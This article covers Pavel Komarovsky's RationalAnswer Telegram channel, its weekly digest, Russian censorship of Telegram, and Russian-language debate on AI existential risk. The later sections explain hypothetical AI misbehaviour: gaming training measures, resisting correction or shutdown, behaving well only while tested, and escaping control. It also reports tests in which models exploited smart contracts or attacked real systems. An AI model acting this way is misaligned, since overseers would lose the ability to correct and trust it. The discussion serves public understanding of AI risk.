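# RationalAnswer: Pavel Komarovsky's Russian-language Telegram channel on investing, rationality and AI

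## The channel, its author and its audience

RationalAnswer is a Russian-language Telegram channel in which Pavel Komarovsky writes about personal finance, rational decision-making and technology. Telegram is a messaging app, and a channel is a feed where the owner posts and subscribers read. Komarovsky also compiles a weekly digest of finance and technology news from Russia and the world. The digest also appears on Habr, a Russian website where users publish articles on technology, some of which are also available in English translation.

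Komarovsky's professional history in finance and the year he started the channel are unconfirmed. A digest that Habr published in early December 2025 gives a fair picture of his output as a whole, though its text names no author. It is probably his, since the weekly schedule, the mix of subjects and the links to "my Telegram channels" all fit him.

### Finance, rationality and technology

The channel takes its name from rationality, the study and practice of forming accurate beliefs and making good decisions, which includes knowing one's own biases. One post recommended in the December digest says that applied rationality need not look like "Spock on steroids", a reference to the emotionless officer in *Star Trek*. A dispute with Vadim Savitsky over reselling tickets prompted the post.

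That post is one of five listed at the end of the digest as bonus material from the writer's channels, and the list mixes subjects. Another post discusses a study of the careers of women in Sweden with genetic infertility, and the causes of the income gap between men and women. Nobody chooses a genetic condition, so the study's appeal is presumably that it can help separate the effect of having children from the effect of wanting them. A third post reports the Russian tax service's position that owners of crypto wallets need not register them.

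The remaining two cast doubt on popular investment promises. One attributes the supposed wonders of dividend investing to ordinary compound interest. The other recommends a story about a man who put money with a "reliable trader" offering 20–30% a month with hundredfold leverage. Such returns are implausible because money growing at 20% a month would increase about ninefold in a year, and at 30% about 23-fold. With hundredfold leverage, borrowed money makes up 99% of the position, so a 1% price move in the wrong direction wipes out the investor's stake.

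Posts like these lean towards passive investing, which means holding a broad, cheap mix of assets for a long time without trying to pick winners. In CFA Institute's *Meet The Hedge Fund Manager Who Asks* (2013), the hedge fund manager Lars Kroijer reduced the case for it to whether you really think you are good enough to beat the market. Anyone who answers no can buy low-cost alternatives, which Kroijer considers easier and, for many investors, likely to produce better results. He was arguing against the conventional view that the stock market rewards discipline and unusual skill in analysis, but his argument works for most people even if such skill exists, because the question is whether a particular investor has it. Answering that takes self-knowledge as well as knowledge of markets, so the channel's interests in finance and rationality overlap here.

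Kroijer's advice assumes an investor can move money freely, which many of Komarovsky's readers presumably can't do. A Russian who accepts the case for a cheap global portfolio still has to find a bank that will help build it. The December news included a European Union plan to put Russia on its money-laundering blacklist from the start of 2026 and a decision by the payments company Revolut to stop some clients topping up accounts with cards from about 50 countries, including nearly all the post-Soviet ones.

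The channel covers technology as news, with artificial intelligence as one of several regular headings. In debates about where AI leads, "AI existential risk" means the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. "Alignment" is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.

### How the outlets feed one another

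The Telegram channel is the centre, and the free digest on Habr links to it for the longer reasoning. The treatment of Larisa Dolina in the December issue is typical. Dolina, a singer, had fallen for fraudsters and sold her apartment, and she was now promising on television to repay the buyer at some later date. The digest covers this in a few lines and links to the channel for an explanation of why the promise was good publicity for Dolina but a doubtful offer for the buyer. A second link leads to a post in which Komarovsky compared sources and concluded that Dolina was the biggest scam victim in Russia in 2024.

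The phrase "my Telegram channels" implies at least one channel besides the main one, though the digest does not name it. Part of the digest covers other people's work. The December issue refers readers to a lawyer, Alexander Malyutin, for what to expect from the Supreme Court in Dolina's case, and to Dima Filonov for an analysis of a new requirement that IT companies fund universities.

The channel also has a private club, which hosted a three-hour lecture called "Personal Finance in the New Reality" in the week before the December digest. Half of the lecture was questions and answers. By the time of the digest, the writer had posted the recording and announced the next lecture, on the returns to expect from different asset classes in 2026. The digest doesn't give the club's price or number of members. Judging by these two lectures, the club offers help with savings, and the technology news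 appears only in the free material.

Faddey's digest *Elon Musk Takes a Hit From His Brainchild*, from about the beginning of June 2025, also sends readers to a channel. Faddey tells them that, because of a holiday, the next issue will be shortened and will appear only on "my channel", and asks them to subscribe so as not to miss it. Another section covers Dwarkesh Patel's interview podcast, which the writer listened to that week, and the interesting points were again posted on the channel. The opening formula and the snail symbols that mark each item match the Habr digest. The text looks like a copy of Komarovsky's series under another name, but it is signed by Faddey, so it is weak evidence about Komarovsky.

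### What the audience figures could measure

No dated count of subscribers, views per post or views on Habr is confirmed for RationalAnswer or for comparable Russian-language channels on finance or AI. The usual figures measure different things, so anyone who finds one should know what it counts.

People quote the channel's subscriber count because Telegram displays it, but the count includes subscribers who have muted the channel or stopped using the app. The number of views on a post is closer to actual readership, though it can include people who saw the post because someone forwarded it, and it can count a person with two accounts twice. A view also shows only that the post appeared on someone's screen, and that person may not have read all of a long digest.

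Analysts therefore combine subscriber and view counts. DFRLab's *What Russia reads on Telegram* (2022) used a measure called engagement rate by reach, which divides the average number of views on a channel's posts by its number of subscribers. A hypothetical channel with 40,000 subscribers and an average of 12,000 views per post would have a rate of 30%. A low rate suggests that subscribers are inactive or were bought. A high rate may reflect loyal subscribers or heavy forwarding to people who don't subscribe, and the rate alone isn't enough to distinguish between them.

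DFRLab took its data from TGStat, a Russia-based analytics service. According to Bellingcat's guide, *TGStat*, the service gathers publicly available Telegram data and tracks a channel's subscription growth, reach and citation index. The citation index would be useful for a writer like Komarovsky, whose influence may come as much from other authors linking to him as from his direct readers.

Bought audiences are a particular worry in his field. Telemetrio's *Doslidzhennia rynku Telegram 2025* (2025), a Ukrainian-language survey of the Telegram market, used AI algorithms, human moderators and checks requested by clients to look for channels with signs of artificially inflated audiences. In October 2025, economy and finance appears to have been the worst category, with 16.8% of channels showing such signs, compared with about 15.7% for cryptocurrencies and about 3.7% for technology and apps.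 These figures are not evidence against RationalAnswer, but they do make a subscriber count alone a less reliable measure of audience for a finance channel than for a technology channel.

Another approach is to count people instead of relying on the counters shown on screen. For *Аудитория Telegram* (2024), a report on Telegram's audience in Russia, the research company Mediascope installed software on the devices of a panel of about 20,000 mobile users and 13,000 desktop users, chosen to represent the country's population. The software logs which sites and apps they visit and for how long. A panel avoids double counting and dead accounts, and it works well for Telegram as a whole, but it is too small to measure one specialist channel. If a channel reached one Russian in 2,000, the mobile panel would contain about ten of its readers, too few to estimate their age or income or to tell whether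 the audience had grown.

The digest also has readers on Habr, but adding Habr's page views to the Telegram total would surely count some people twice. Others see the digest only in translation, or in a copy like Faddey's, which a count of Habr's readers would not include.

### Publishing under Roskomnadzor

Komarovsky's main outlet depends on Telegram, an app that the Russian state has been trying to restrict. A law signed in August 2024 obliges the owners of channels with more than 10,000 subscribers to give their details to Roskomnadzor, the state agency that regulates media and blocks websites and apps. Russian law also requires publishers to label any organisation on the state's list of "foreign agents" when they mention it. When the December digest recommends a guide by the business publication The Bell to what awaits Russian passport holders in the EU, it therefore adds "(foreign agents)"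 after the name. The writer can still use The Bell's reporting, but the label puts an official warning next to a source that the writer evidently considers useful.

The same digest shows that careless wording can lead to fines. Two Telegram users were each fined a thousand rubles over symbols in their nicknames, one of them a star, that the authorities tied to a banned "extremist movement". The nationalist party LDPR was also proposing fines of up to 500,000 rubles for "systematic humiliation" of people online or in the media. Komarovsky attaches a joke to nearly every item, often at the expense of officials and celebrities, so such a law could affect him.

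At that point Telegram seemed fairly safe. Roskomnadzor had just blocked FaceTime and Snapchat, and WhatsApp was already running slowly, but Svintsov, a deputy on the parliamentary committee on IT policy, said there were no plans to block Telegram. The explanation, as the digest relates it, was that most of the blocked services were American and worked with Western intelligence, while Telegram operated from friendly Dubai and did not refuse to cooperate with the "right" authorities. About two months later, Mediazona's *No country for Telegram* (2026) reported that Roskomnadzor had confirmed on 10 February 2026, after weeks of intermittent disruption, that it was throttling the app. The agency cited persistent failure to comply with Russian law and poor protection of users' data. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) reported that a Moscow court had fined Telegram 10.8 million rubles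 (about $140,000) for leaving up content banned in Russia, and that six more cases were pending. CPJ called the slowdown an attempt to silence independent journalism.

Russia had already tried to block Telegram in 2018. East View Press' *Letter From the Editors* traces the conflict to the "Yarovaya package", laws that required messaging services to verify their users' identities and give encryption keys to the FSB, the security service. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, refused. The 2018 block failed, partly for technical reasons and partly because of public anger; a rally in Moscow reportedly drew 10,000 people. By 2026 Roskomnadzor had deep packet inspection, equipment that examines internet traffic as it passes and can recognise and slow one particular service. Durov responded that Telegram "stands for freedom and privacy", as quoted by Sobhan (2026) in *Telegram CEO vows to fight for app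 amid Russia pressure*. The Kremlin and the courts also used the app, as Sobhan notes, so the restrictions inconvenienced the state as well.

Mediazona describes frequent lost connections and long delays in loading media files on Telegram, which should hurt RationalAnswer's recordings and illustrated posts more than its plain text. The copy on Habr becomes more valuable because it loads without Telegram. The slowdown also makes the audience figures harder to interpret. A fall in views after February 2026 could mean that readers had lost interest or that the posts would not open, and the subscriber count would barely change in either case. East View Press cites a report by the Telegram news channel Baza that a complete block would follow on 1 April 2026. Whether it did, and how easily readers in Russia can open the app now, is unconfirmed.

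## How the weekly digest reports AI progress and its economic effects

The digest treats AI mainly as business news and gives it a modest share of the space. The issue that Habr published in early December 2025 has 37 items under 11 headings, with four items under "AI News". Three items cover Roskomnadzor's blocks and related restrictions, and nine more cover fines, bills and rules from the Russian authorities. The headings for those nine play on the "mad printer", a Russian nickname for a parliament that passes laws very quickly. The digest attributes measures the writer likes to the "good printer".

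### The form of an item

A typical item gives a fact, names a source and ends with a joke. Some also link to a longer post, and many have a picture with a second joke in the caption. The lead AI item in December, for example, reported that The Information, a technology news site, had obtained internal correspondence in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "red alert" because of growing competition from Google. According to the item, OpenAI was moving staff from less essential projects to ChatGPT, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 might appear soon, and another forthcoming model had the code name Garlic. The caption joked that people had been wrong to laugh at "investments in garlic at 68%", since whoever offered them clearly had inside knowledge of the AI market.

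The heading over the AI items, "OpenAI is having a panic attack", exaggerates the news in the item, since companies often reassign staff when a competitor catches up.

Some of the jokes help readers judge how seriously to take the news. In the item on Anthropic's test of AI agents, the writer laments that the model earned its millions on a "demo account", the practice mode that brokers offer to beginners. Readers of a finance digest will understand that nobody lost any money. In the June 2025 text signed by Faddey, probably a copy of Komarovsky's digest, the writer mentions that the robots in a Chinese boxing match stood only 1.32 metres tall and that human operators controlled them. He then says the time to get nervous will be when China holds a robot biathlon, a sport that combines skiing with rifle shooting.

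The digest's writer jokes about the State Duma's plans for labelling AI-made content without explaining them. Deputies first wanted to label content from neural networks, and a later proposal was to label content from people. The writer jokingly suggests adding a registry and a 3% tax on "meat content" before the final reading. The item leaves out the bill's name and what publishers would have to do, so readers who post online can't tell whether to prepare for it. It also leaves out the point that labelling human work makes sense only if people expect most content to come from machines.

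None of the AI items in December mentions a longer post on the channel, while two of the three items on Larisa Dolina's apartment do. This suggests that the writer had spent more time on the apartment story that week.

### The share of AI items

Five of the 37 items in December (about 14%) concerned AI if the labelling plan counts, compared with five of 30 (about 17%) in June. Only three of June's five were under the AI heading. The other two were in sections on Telegram and Elon Musk.

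| Main subject of the item | June 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Products and competition | 3 | 3 |
| Company finance and deals | 2 | 0 |
| Regulation | 0 | 1 |
| Safety and security | 0 | 1 |
| Jobs | 0 | 0 |
| All AI items | 5 of 30 | 5 of 37 |

Sorting the items involves some judgement. A June item on putting Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, into Telegram counts here as product news, though money was a large part of the story. A December item on SpaceX does not count because it mentions OpenAI's valuation only in passing. Neither issue has an item on human extinction or loss of control. Cryptocurrency got more attention than AI in June, with eight items under two separate headings.

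Two issues are about 4% of a year's output, so finding no items on jobs in them is limited evidence about the whole year. If one in ten of the digest's AI items dealt with jobs, a run of ten would contain none on jobs about 35% of the time (0.9 to the power of ten), so the digest could well have covered jobs now and then. If the true share were three in ten, the chance would be below 3%. Jobs were therefore probably not a leading theme in 2025, but it is hard to conclude much more. The calculation also treats the items as independent, which is not quite right because two of the June items came from one deal, for an OpenAI data centre in Abu Dhabi.

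The split in 2026 is unconfirmed and could easily be different, because the news was different. Marketing Link's *AI and Marketing News Digest for July 2026* (2026), a round-up for advertisers, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models had attacked real systems during tests, and called this the month's biggest AI scandal. A general technology digest probably covered the story too, since it had reached even a marketing blog.

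### Accuracy

Two other news reviews support the "red alert" story. In *Highlights of the week*, which covers the same week for the investment site Oninvest, Kleimenova writes that OpenAI had introduced a "code red" to improve ChatGPT urgently. CADEP and NISS's *AI Frontiers* (2025), a Ukrainian digest of AI news, also reports the "code red", and its headline ties the decision to Google's Gemini overtaking ChatGPT in benchmarks. "Red alert" is presumably "code red" translated into Russian and back. All three accounts may come from the same leak, so their agreement is better evidence that the digest relayed the story correctly than that the leak was genuine.

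The digest doesn't say what Google's competition consisted of. The closest it comes is an item on ChatGPT's third anniversary, which cites Financial Times statistics showing that Gemini began to catch up with ChatGPT in the pace of app downloads in the second half of 2025. Perplexity, an AI search service, was also gaining. But downloads count new installations, so they may slow while use keeps growing if most interested people already have the app. These figures are therefore weaker evidence of trouble at OpenAI than a fall in active users would be.

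The writer's suspicion about advertisements was reasonable. Users were reporting small banners at the end of ChatGPT's messages, and according to the digest, OpenAI's employees insisted that the banners only looked like ads and that nobody was paying for them. By July 2026 ChatGPT carried advertising, and Marketing Link was listing new formats and bidding tools for it. The December banners may not have been paid ads, but a reader who took the item as a hint about OpenAI's future revenue was right.

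The digest's claim that most needs checking is that Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 made $4.6 million in an hour in a test run by Anthropic. In the test, AI agents attacked smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. A mistake in those rules can let a stranger take the money. Anthropic used local copies of three blockchains (Ethereum, Binance Smart Chain and Base) and measured the results in dollars that the agents could have stolen in reality.

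AI agents can find and exploit such flaws, but the $4.6 million figure is hard to interpret without more detail. It is unconfirmed whether the sum belongs to Opus 4.5 alone or to several models together, which contracts it covers, and where the one-hour figure comes from. If thieves had already robbed some of the contracts, the method could have been in a model's training data, and repeating it would be less of an achievement than finding a new flaw. A score in dollars also depends on how much money each contract held, so one contract with a large balance and a simple flaw can add more to the total than dozens of difficult ones.

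The June issue describes how Avi Eisenberg took $110 million from the cryptocurrency platform Mango Markets in 2022 and argued that he had only used the rules in its code. That is about 24 times the sum in Anthropic's test. The economic worry about AI agents is probably less the amount taken in one attack than how cheaply someone could repeat it, but the digest doesn't say how much the test cost.

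The June issue also has the best fact-checking in either digest. Russian-language media were reporting the bankruptcy of Builder.AI, a London start-up that had passed off the work of hundreds of Indian programmers as the output of "Natasha AI". The writer objects that the deception had been public since 2019 and that the company later grew to be worth more than $1 billion. Its financial problems came from inflated revenue figures, which alarmed creditors and led them to start seizing its property. The writer credits Nikita Likhachev, who had examined the case on Twitter. The correction matters to investors because it shifts the focus from fake AI to false accounts, which can sink a company in any industry.

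In the same issue the writer complains that Telegram channels had repeated a banker's theory about property developers as an "established fact", though the banker had offered no evidence. By that standard, the digest needed a second source for its unconfirmed report that the United Arab Emirates will be the first country to give all its citizens and residents free ChatGPT Plus subscriptions. Plus cost $20 a month and the country has at least 10 million residents, so the subscriptions would cost about $2.4 billion a year at list price. The writer doesn't ask who would pay, but does wonder why anyone would build a data centre in a desert, where cooling is harder.

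### Valuations, jobs and investors

The writer doesn't set out a view in either issue on whether AI is a bubble, how it will affect employment or how an investor should respond. Remarks on particular deals show what the writer thinks about AI and money.

The digest's fullest reasoning is about Telegram's dealings with xAI. Pavel Durov announced a one-year partnership that would bring Grok to all Telegram users. In return xAI would give Telegram $300 million in cash and shares, plus half the revenue from Grok subscriptions sold through the app. Musk replied that "no deal has been signed", and Durov then called it an agreement in principle. The digest attributes Durov's haste to Telegram's bond issue, which raised $1.7 billion and was announced almost immediately afterwards.

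Prospective lenders to a company welcome news of an AI partnership, and the sums make the digest's suspicion plausible. Interest on the bonds, at 9%, is $153 million a year, so the promised $300 million equals almost two years of interest, although part of it would be in shares. More than $950 million of the borrowing was to repay bonds from 2021, which leaves less than $750 million of new money. However, the digest's only evidence of Durov's motive is the timing.

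After the Wall Street Journal reported that a new funding round might value SpaceX at $800 billion, putting it ahead of OpenAI again, the writer joked that rivalry between Altman and Musk now seemed to be the main driver of growth in private American investment. Within two weeks, Kleimenova's *Highlights of the week* for 15–19 December reported that a new investor could value OpenAI at $830 billion, which would put it back ahead of SpaceX.

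Prices for private companies can jump like this because they are based on very few transactions. If an investor pays $8 billion for 1% of a company, the whole company is valued at $800 billion, even though nobody has tried to sell the other 99%. The joke has a point, because a few enthusiastic backers can raise such a price a lot. That doesn't settle whether OpenAI's price was too high, and the digest doesn't compare the price with the company's revenue or costs.

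The writer warns about bubbles more readily outside AI. He advises the sponsors of a Russian bill that would allow digital financial assets backed by mortgages to rewatch *The Big Short*, a film about investors who bet against American mortgage securities before the 2008 crash. In the June issue, he makes fun of listed companies whose shares jump after they invest heavily in cryptocurrency, though GameStop's shares had not jumped after its recent $513 million bitcoin purchase.

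Kleimenova reports that in the week of the December digest, Michael Burry, one of the investors in *The Big Short*, was criticising the big American technology companies for hidden costs and for diluting their shareholders' capital. The digest covers neither this nor Anthropic's possible stock market listing, which CADEP and NISS include in their December market news. Both stories would have suited a publication for private investors, so their absence suggests that the writer was not closely following the argument about AI valuations that week.

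The digest has even less on jobs. It doesn't mention that Meta was preparing major layoffs, which Kleimenova's review of the same week reports, though AI may have had little to do with them. The only workers whose jobs come up in the AI items are OpenAI's reassigned employees and Builder.AI's programmers, who did work that the company attributed to AI.

No item tells readers to buy or avoid AI shares, but the June issue explains a tax advantage of index funds, which hold the shares in a market index. A bill from Donald Trump would raise the tax on the investment income of the largest American universities from 1.4% to 21%. The writer expects universities to respond by moving money from hedge funds into index funds, which they can hold for years without generating extra taxable profits.

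A passive investor would hold AI companies at whatever weight they have in the market. In 2025, someone with a broad American stock fund owned shares in Nvidia and Google's parent company, but not in OpenAI, which was private. This approach would fit the channel's general leaning, but Komarovsky's own advice on AI shares and his view of AI's effect on jobs are unconfirmed. His club's lecture on expected returns would have been an obvious occasion to discuss the shares.

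## AI existential risk in Komarovsky's writing and in other Russian-language texts

No confirmed text by Komarovsky argues for or against AI existential risk, and the digests mention this risk only in passing. He supposedly co-wrote the 2023 Habr explainers of ChatGPT and GPT-4 with Igor Kotenkov, but this is unconfirmed. Other Russian-language texts explain the arguments about existential risk more fully, and some have a readership similar to his.

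### Where the digests come near the subject

Habr's *Cryptocurrencies* page lists the December 2025 digest under the title "Roskomnadzor tries to block EVERYTHING, plus a red alert level at OpenAI". The alert was about competition from Google, not AI safety.

The story has some bearing on safety because a company that fears losing its lead has a reason to shorten its testing. The digest doesn't list the projects that lost staff to ChatGPT. The alert made OpenAI's models a little more dangerous if those staff came from safety research, but it probably made no difference if they came from shopping or advertising tools.

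The December item on smart contracts is closer to the subject, but Anthropic had told its agents to attack. The test measured what a model can do for someone who wants to steal, not whether a model would steal without being asked.

The only remark about when to worry is a joke about waiting for a robot biathlon, in the June text signed by Faddey. In the joke, the danger is a machine with a rifle. People who take existential risk seriously mostly worry about software, which could do great harm without a body, through computer networks or by paying and persuading people.

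### The argument as Russian readers can find it

The fullest version of the case is in *Обзор катастрофических рисков ИИ* ("An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks"), a Russian translation of a survey from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside wrote it for people who know almost nothing about AI safety, though the introductory note assumes some awareness of recent progress. The survey brings together risks that earlier work had mostly treated one at a time and sorts them into four groups: deliberate misuse, races between companies or countries, careless organisations, and AI systems that escape human control.

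The argument that AI could escape human control starts with goals. Developers can't write down everything they want from a system, so they train it on something they can measure, such as a game score or users' ratings of its answers. The measure never matches the aim exactly. A weak system may do what its developers hoped because it can't find a better way to score, but a more capable one is more likely to find ways of scoring well that nobody intended.

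Readers of the June digest already had a good example of this from finance. The code of Mango Markets let Avi Eisenberg make a fortune, which its designers never intended. Prosecutors rejected his defence that he had only used the rules and had him arrested, but Faddey reported in the digest that a court had just acquitted him. Faddey doesn't connect the case with AI, but it shows how large the gap can be between the rules people write and the outcome they want, and how someone clever enough can profit from it.

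A fault like that would matter less if developers could always find it and retrain the system. The argument that they might not be able to is more contentious. Whatever goal a system has, it will usually achieve less of it if someone switches it off or changes the goal. A system that understood this would have a reason to resist correction, or to behave well for as long as it thought its makers were testing it.

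The same June issue includes a precedent for the second possibility. Four former Volkswagen managers had received prison sentences of up to four and a half years over software that recognised emissions tests and understated the results. Volkswagen's staff built that behaviour into the cars deliberately, whereas the worry about AI is that training could produce something similar without anyone intending it. There would then be no engineer to question and no obvious line of code to look for.

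Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued hardest for the last step, from a system that resists correction to the death of everyone. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site with a Russian edition, reported his case in *AI Expert Warns of Superintelligent AI Threats*. On the podcast Hard Fork, Yudkowsky said that something very powerful and indifferent to you "generally destroys you", whether on purpose or as a side effect.

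In this argument, an AI could wipe out humanity without hating it, much as people who build a dam flood a valley without hating the animals there. But people who care a little about animals sometimes move a dam or pay to save a species, which suggests a possible objection. Much depends on whether training would leave a very capable AI with some regard for humans. Yudkowsky assumes it would have none. If it had a little, and keeping humans alive took few of its resources, the outcome might be bad but short of extinction.

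The argument also has several steps, so people who accept its general shape can disagree widely about the odds. Suppose disaster requires that someone builds a system far more capable than people, that its goals come out wrong, that nobody corrects it in time, and that the result is catastrophic. If each of these four steps has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the overall probability is about 6%, but at 90% per step it is about 66%. None of these texts offers enough evidence to settle the individual figures, and a critic of the calculation could add that disaster could happen in more than one way.

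Views on what to do also differ. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a longer list of more ordinary measures, including legal liability for developers, outside audits and more safety research. The open letter of March 2023 falls between these positions. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

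The letter quickly reached Russian readers through informal channels, including a Linux users' forum thread titled *Илон Маск и Стив Возняк призывают немедленно остановить обучение ИИ* ("Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak call for an immediate halt to AI training"). A user there translated what seemed to be the main point and pasted further extracts in English, saying he was too lazy to translate them. The letter asked four consecutive questions, about propaganda, jobs, non-human minds and loss of control over civilisation, but he translated only the last two. At least one Russian reader therefore took the letter as a warning about losing control, although it gave equal space to more familiar problems.

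### Objections from Russian-speaking writers

Several Russian-speaking writers think the danger is exaggerated or that people are looking for it in the wrong place. None of them was responding to Komarovsky, so there is no reply from him.

The bluntest objection came from ya polkovnik (Russian for "I am a colonel"), a commenter on LessWrong, an English-language forum about rationality and AI. He was responding to AISafety.info, an introductory website that mentions AI's unexpected success at playing Go, writing text and code, and modelling proteins. He said that no single system could do all of these things, and that any such system could be closed with alt+F4, the keyboard shortcut for closing a program. He also thought that other technologies were just as autonomous and dangerous.

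The point about single-purpose systems was fair for a program that could only play Go. It is much less convincing now that one general model writes prose and code, solves mathematical problems and works through long tasks on a computer.

His point about the off switch holds up better, since a company can still shut down a model that runs in its own data centre. But that protects people only if someone notices the problem in time and is willing to act. A company that earns money from a model its customers depend on will hesitate to turn it off on suspicion alone. The July 2026 reports of models attacking real systems during tests also suggest that a model can do damage before anyone tries to shut it down.

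Shutting down a data centre also wouldn't stop a machine that can run without it. The Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a Moscow foreign-policy think tank, expects smaller and less power-hungry models to run inside robots without access to large server clusters, which it says could make compact, autonomous weapons possible. RIAC is concerned there with what armies might build, which falls under misuse in the American survey. But the same change would make it harder to recall a faulty model, because its owners would have to reach every device that held a copy.

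Aleksandr Khomyakov, an invited speaker at a philosophy seminar in Moscow, objected on different grounds. According to HSE University's *Why Badly Trained AI Is a Bigger Threat Than a Robot Uprising*, the seminar concluded that people needn't worry about a machine uprising at the present level of AI, and that the nearer threats were badly trained systems in important fields and attempts to use AI to control people's lives.

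This is a sensible order of priorities for someone deciding what to regulate first. It is less convincing as an objection to existential risk, because the argument for existential risk starts from bad training. For example, a bank might train a model to avoid bad loans, and the model might instead learn to refuse anyone from a poor district, which the bank didn't want. Hendrycks and colleagues fear the same fault in systems that are much more capable and much harder to correct. Khomyakov disagrees with them largely about timing, and because his judgement rests on "the present level" of AI, it has to be made again as that level rises.

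ForkLog's *The big, bad AI that isn't* criticizes the people who predict AI doom. It says that some businessperson or celebrity makes such a prediction at least once a week, and that a famous person with a gloomy forecast makes an easy headline. It argues that these stories increasingly look like "hollow marketing" or plain confusion, and asks who benefits from them.

The suspicion is reasonable when the speaker sells AI, because saying a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. It applies less well to Yudkowsky, who has a book to sell but wants the companies to stop, so he is unlikely to be advertising them. A speaker with a bad motive can still be right, so asking who gains can't replace examining the argument.

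The essay also says that chatbots lie brazenly and can't remember five lines of dialogue. The complaint about memory is out of date, since current models can work with a whole book at once. Lying was always a strange reason to feel safe, because a system that gives false answers is harder to check, and people worried about control want most of all to be able to check it.

Alexei Semenov, a mathematician and member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, starts from a different idea of AI. In *Искусственный интеллект в обществе* ("Artificial Intelligence in Society", 2023), he treats revolutions in information technology as extensions of the human personality. Writing could be an early example, since it lets people keep memories outside their heads. On this view, the natural question about a new model is what it will enable people to do.

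The argument for existential risk treats an advanced AI as a separate agent with its own goals. Whether that description fits better than one of AI as an extension of its user depends on how people use the system. Someone who asks a chatbot to correct a letter is using a tool and can reject the result. The second description fits less well when an agent works alone for hours and the user sees only the end product. Semenov's article does review the main public documents that express concern about AI, and he describes events in the field as a singularity, a word that usually means change too fast for people to foresee or steer.

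### How unusual the subject is in Russian

No systematic comparison of Russian-language channels and publications has been confirmed, so any claim that AI existential risk is rarely discussed in Russian rests on examples. A few texts can show that the subject is discussed, but texts chosen because they discuss AI danger can't show how common such writing is.

Russian-language writing on AI existential risk predates ChatGPT. Alexey Turchin, a Russian researcher, was publishing books on global catastrophes, with AI among the causes, more than a decade earlier. During the coronavirus pandemic, Vladimir Gusakov, who headed the National Academy of Sciences of Belarus, a state body, wrote *Искусственный и человеческий интеллект* ("Artificial and Human Intelligence") for the academy's magazine. The article lists a singularity driven by the exponential growth of AI among the world's neglected problems,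 alongside climate change, energy and food. It groups the singularity with the spread of the internet into every part of life, and soon turns to Google and the other technology giants. This suggests a broader unease about technology and the companies behind it, and perhaps less interest in how a machine might come to have the wrong goals.

The idea has also reached the popular press. Samara University's *Will the Neural Network Replace People?* (2024) republished an article from the Samara edition of *Argumenty i Fakty*, a mass-market weekly, in which the editors asked experts how real the threat of a "rise of the machines" or a cyberwar was. The headline advertises a forecast of the probability. The article treats people losing their jobs to neural networks and a neural network taking over the planet as parts of the same story, which obscures how different the evidence for the two is.

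There is already some evidence about AI's effect on jobs. Teplitsa (2024), a Russian-language site on technology for activists and non-profits, reported that eight months after ChatGPT's release, orders for writing and coding on one of the largest freelance exchanges had fallen by 21% relative to orders for work that was harder to automate, such as video editing and Excel tasks. This comparison helps to separate ChatGPT's effect from a general slump in freelancing, which would have reduced both kinds of orders. Nobody can measure extinction in this way, because it would happen only once and nobody would be left to collect the data. This may be partly why a practical publication such as Teplitsa covers jobs and the dishonest use of AI.

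It would be more unusual for a personal finance writer to explain existential risk at length to readers who came for advice about their savings. Komarovsky may have done so, but there is no sign of it in the two digests. Habr listed the December issue on its English-language cryptocurrency page, which wouldn't have drawn many readers interested in AI safety. The digest had a reach of about 1,000, compared with 6,800 for the next article on the page, a technical guide to connecting AI tools to a decentralised network called Cocoon.

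ForkLog is the closest comparison to RationalAnswer because it is also aimed at people interested in money and technology. The site carried both Yudkowsky's warning and a scornful essay about such warnings.
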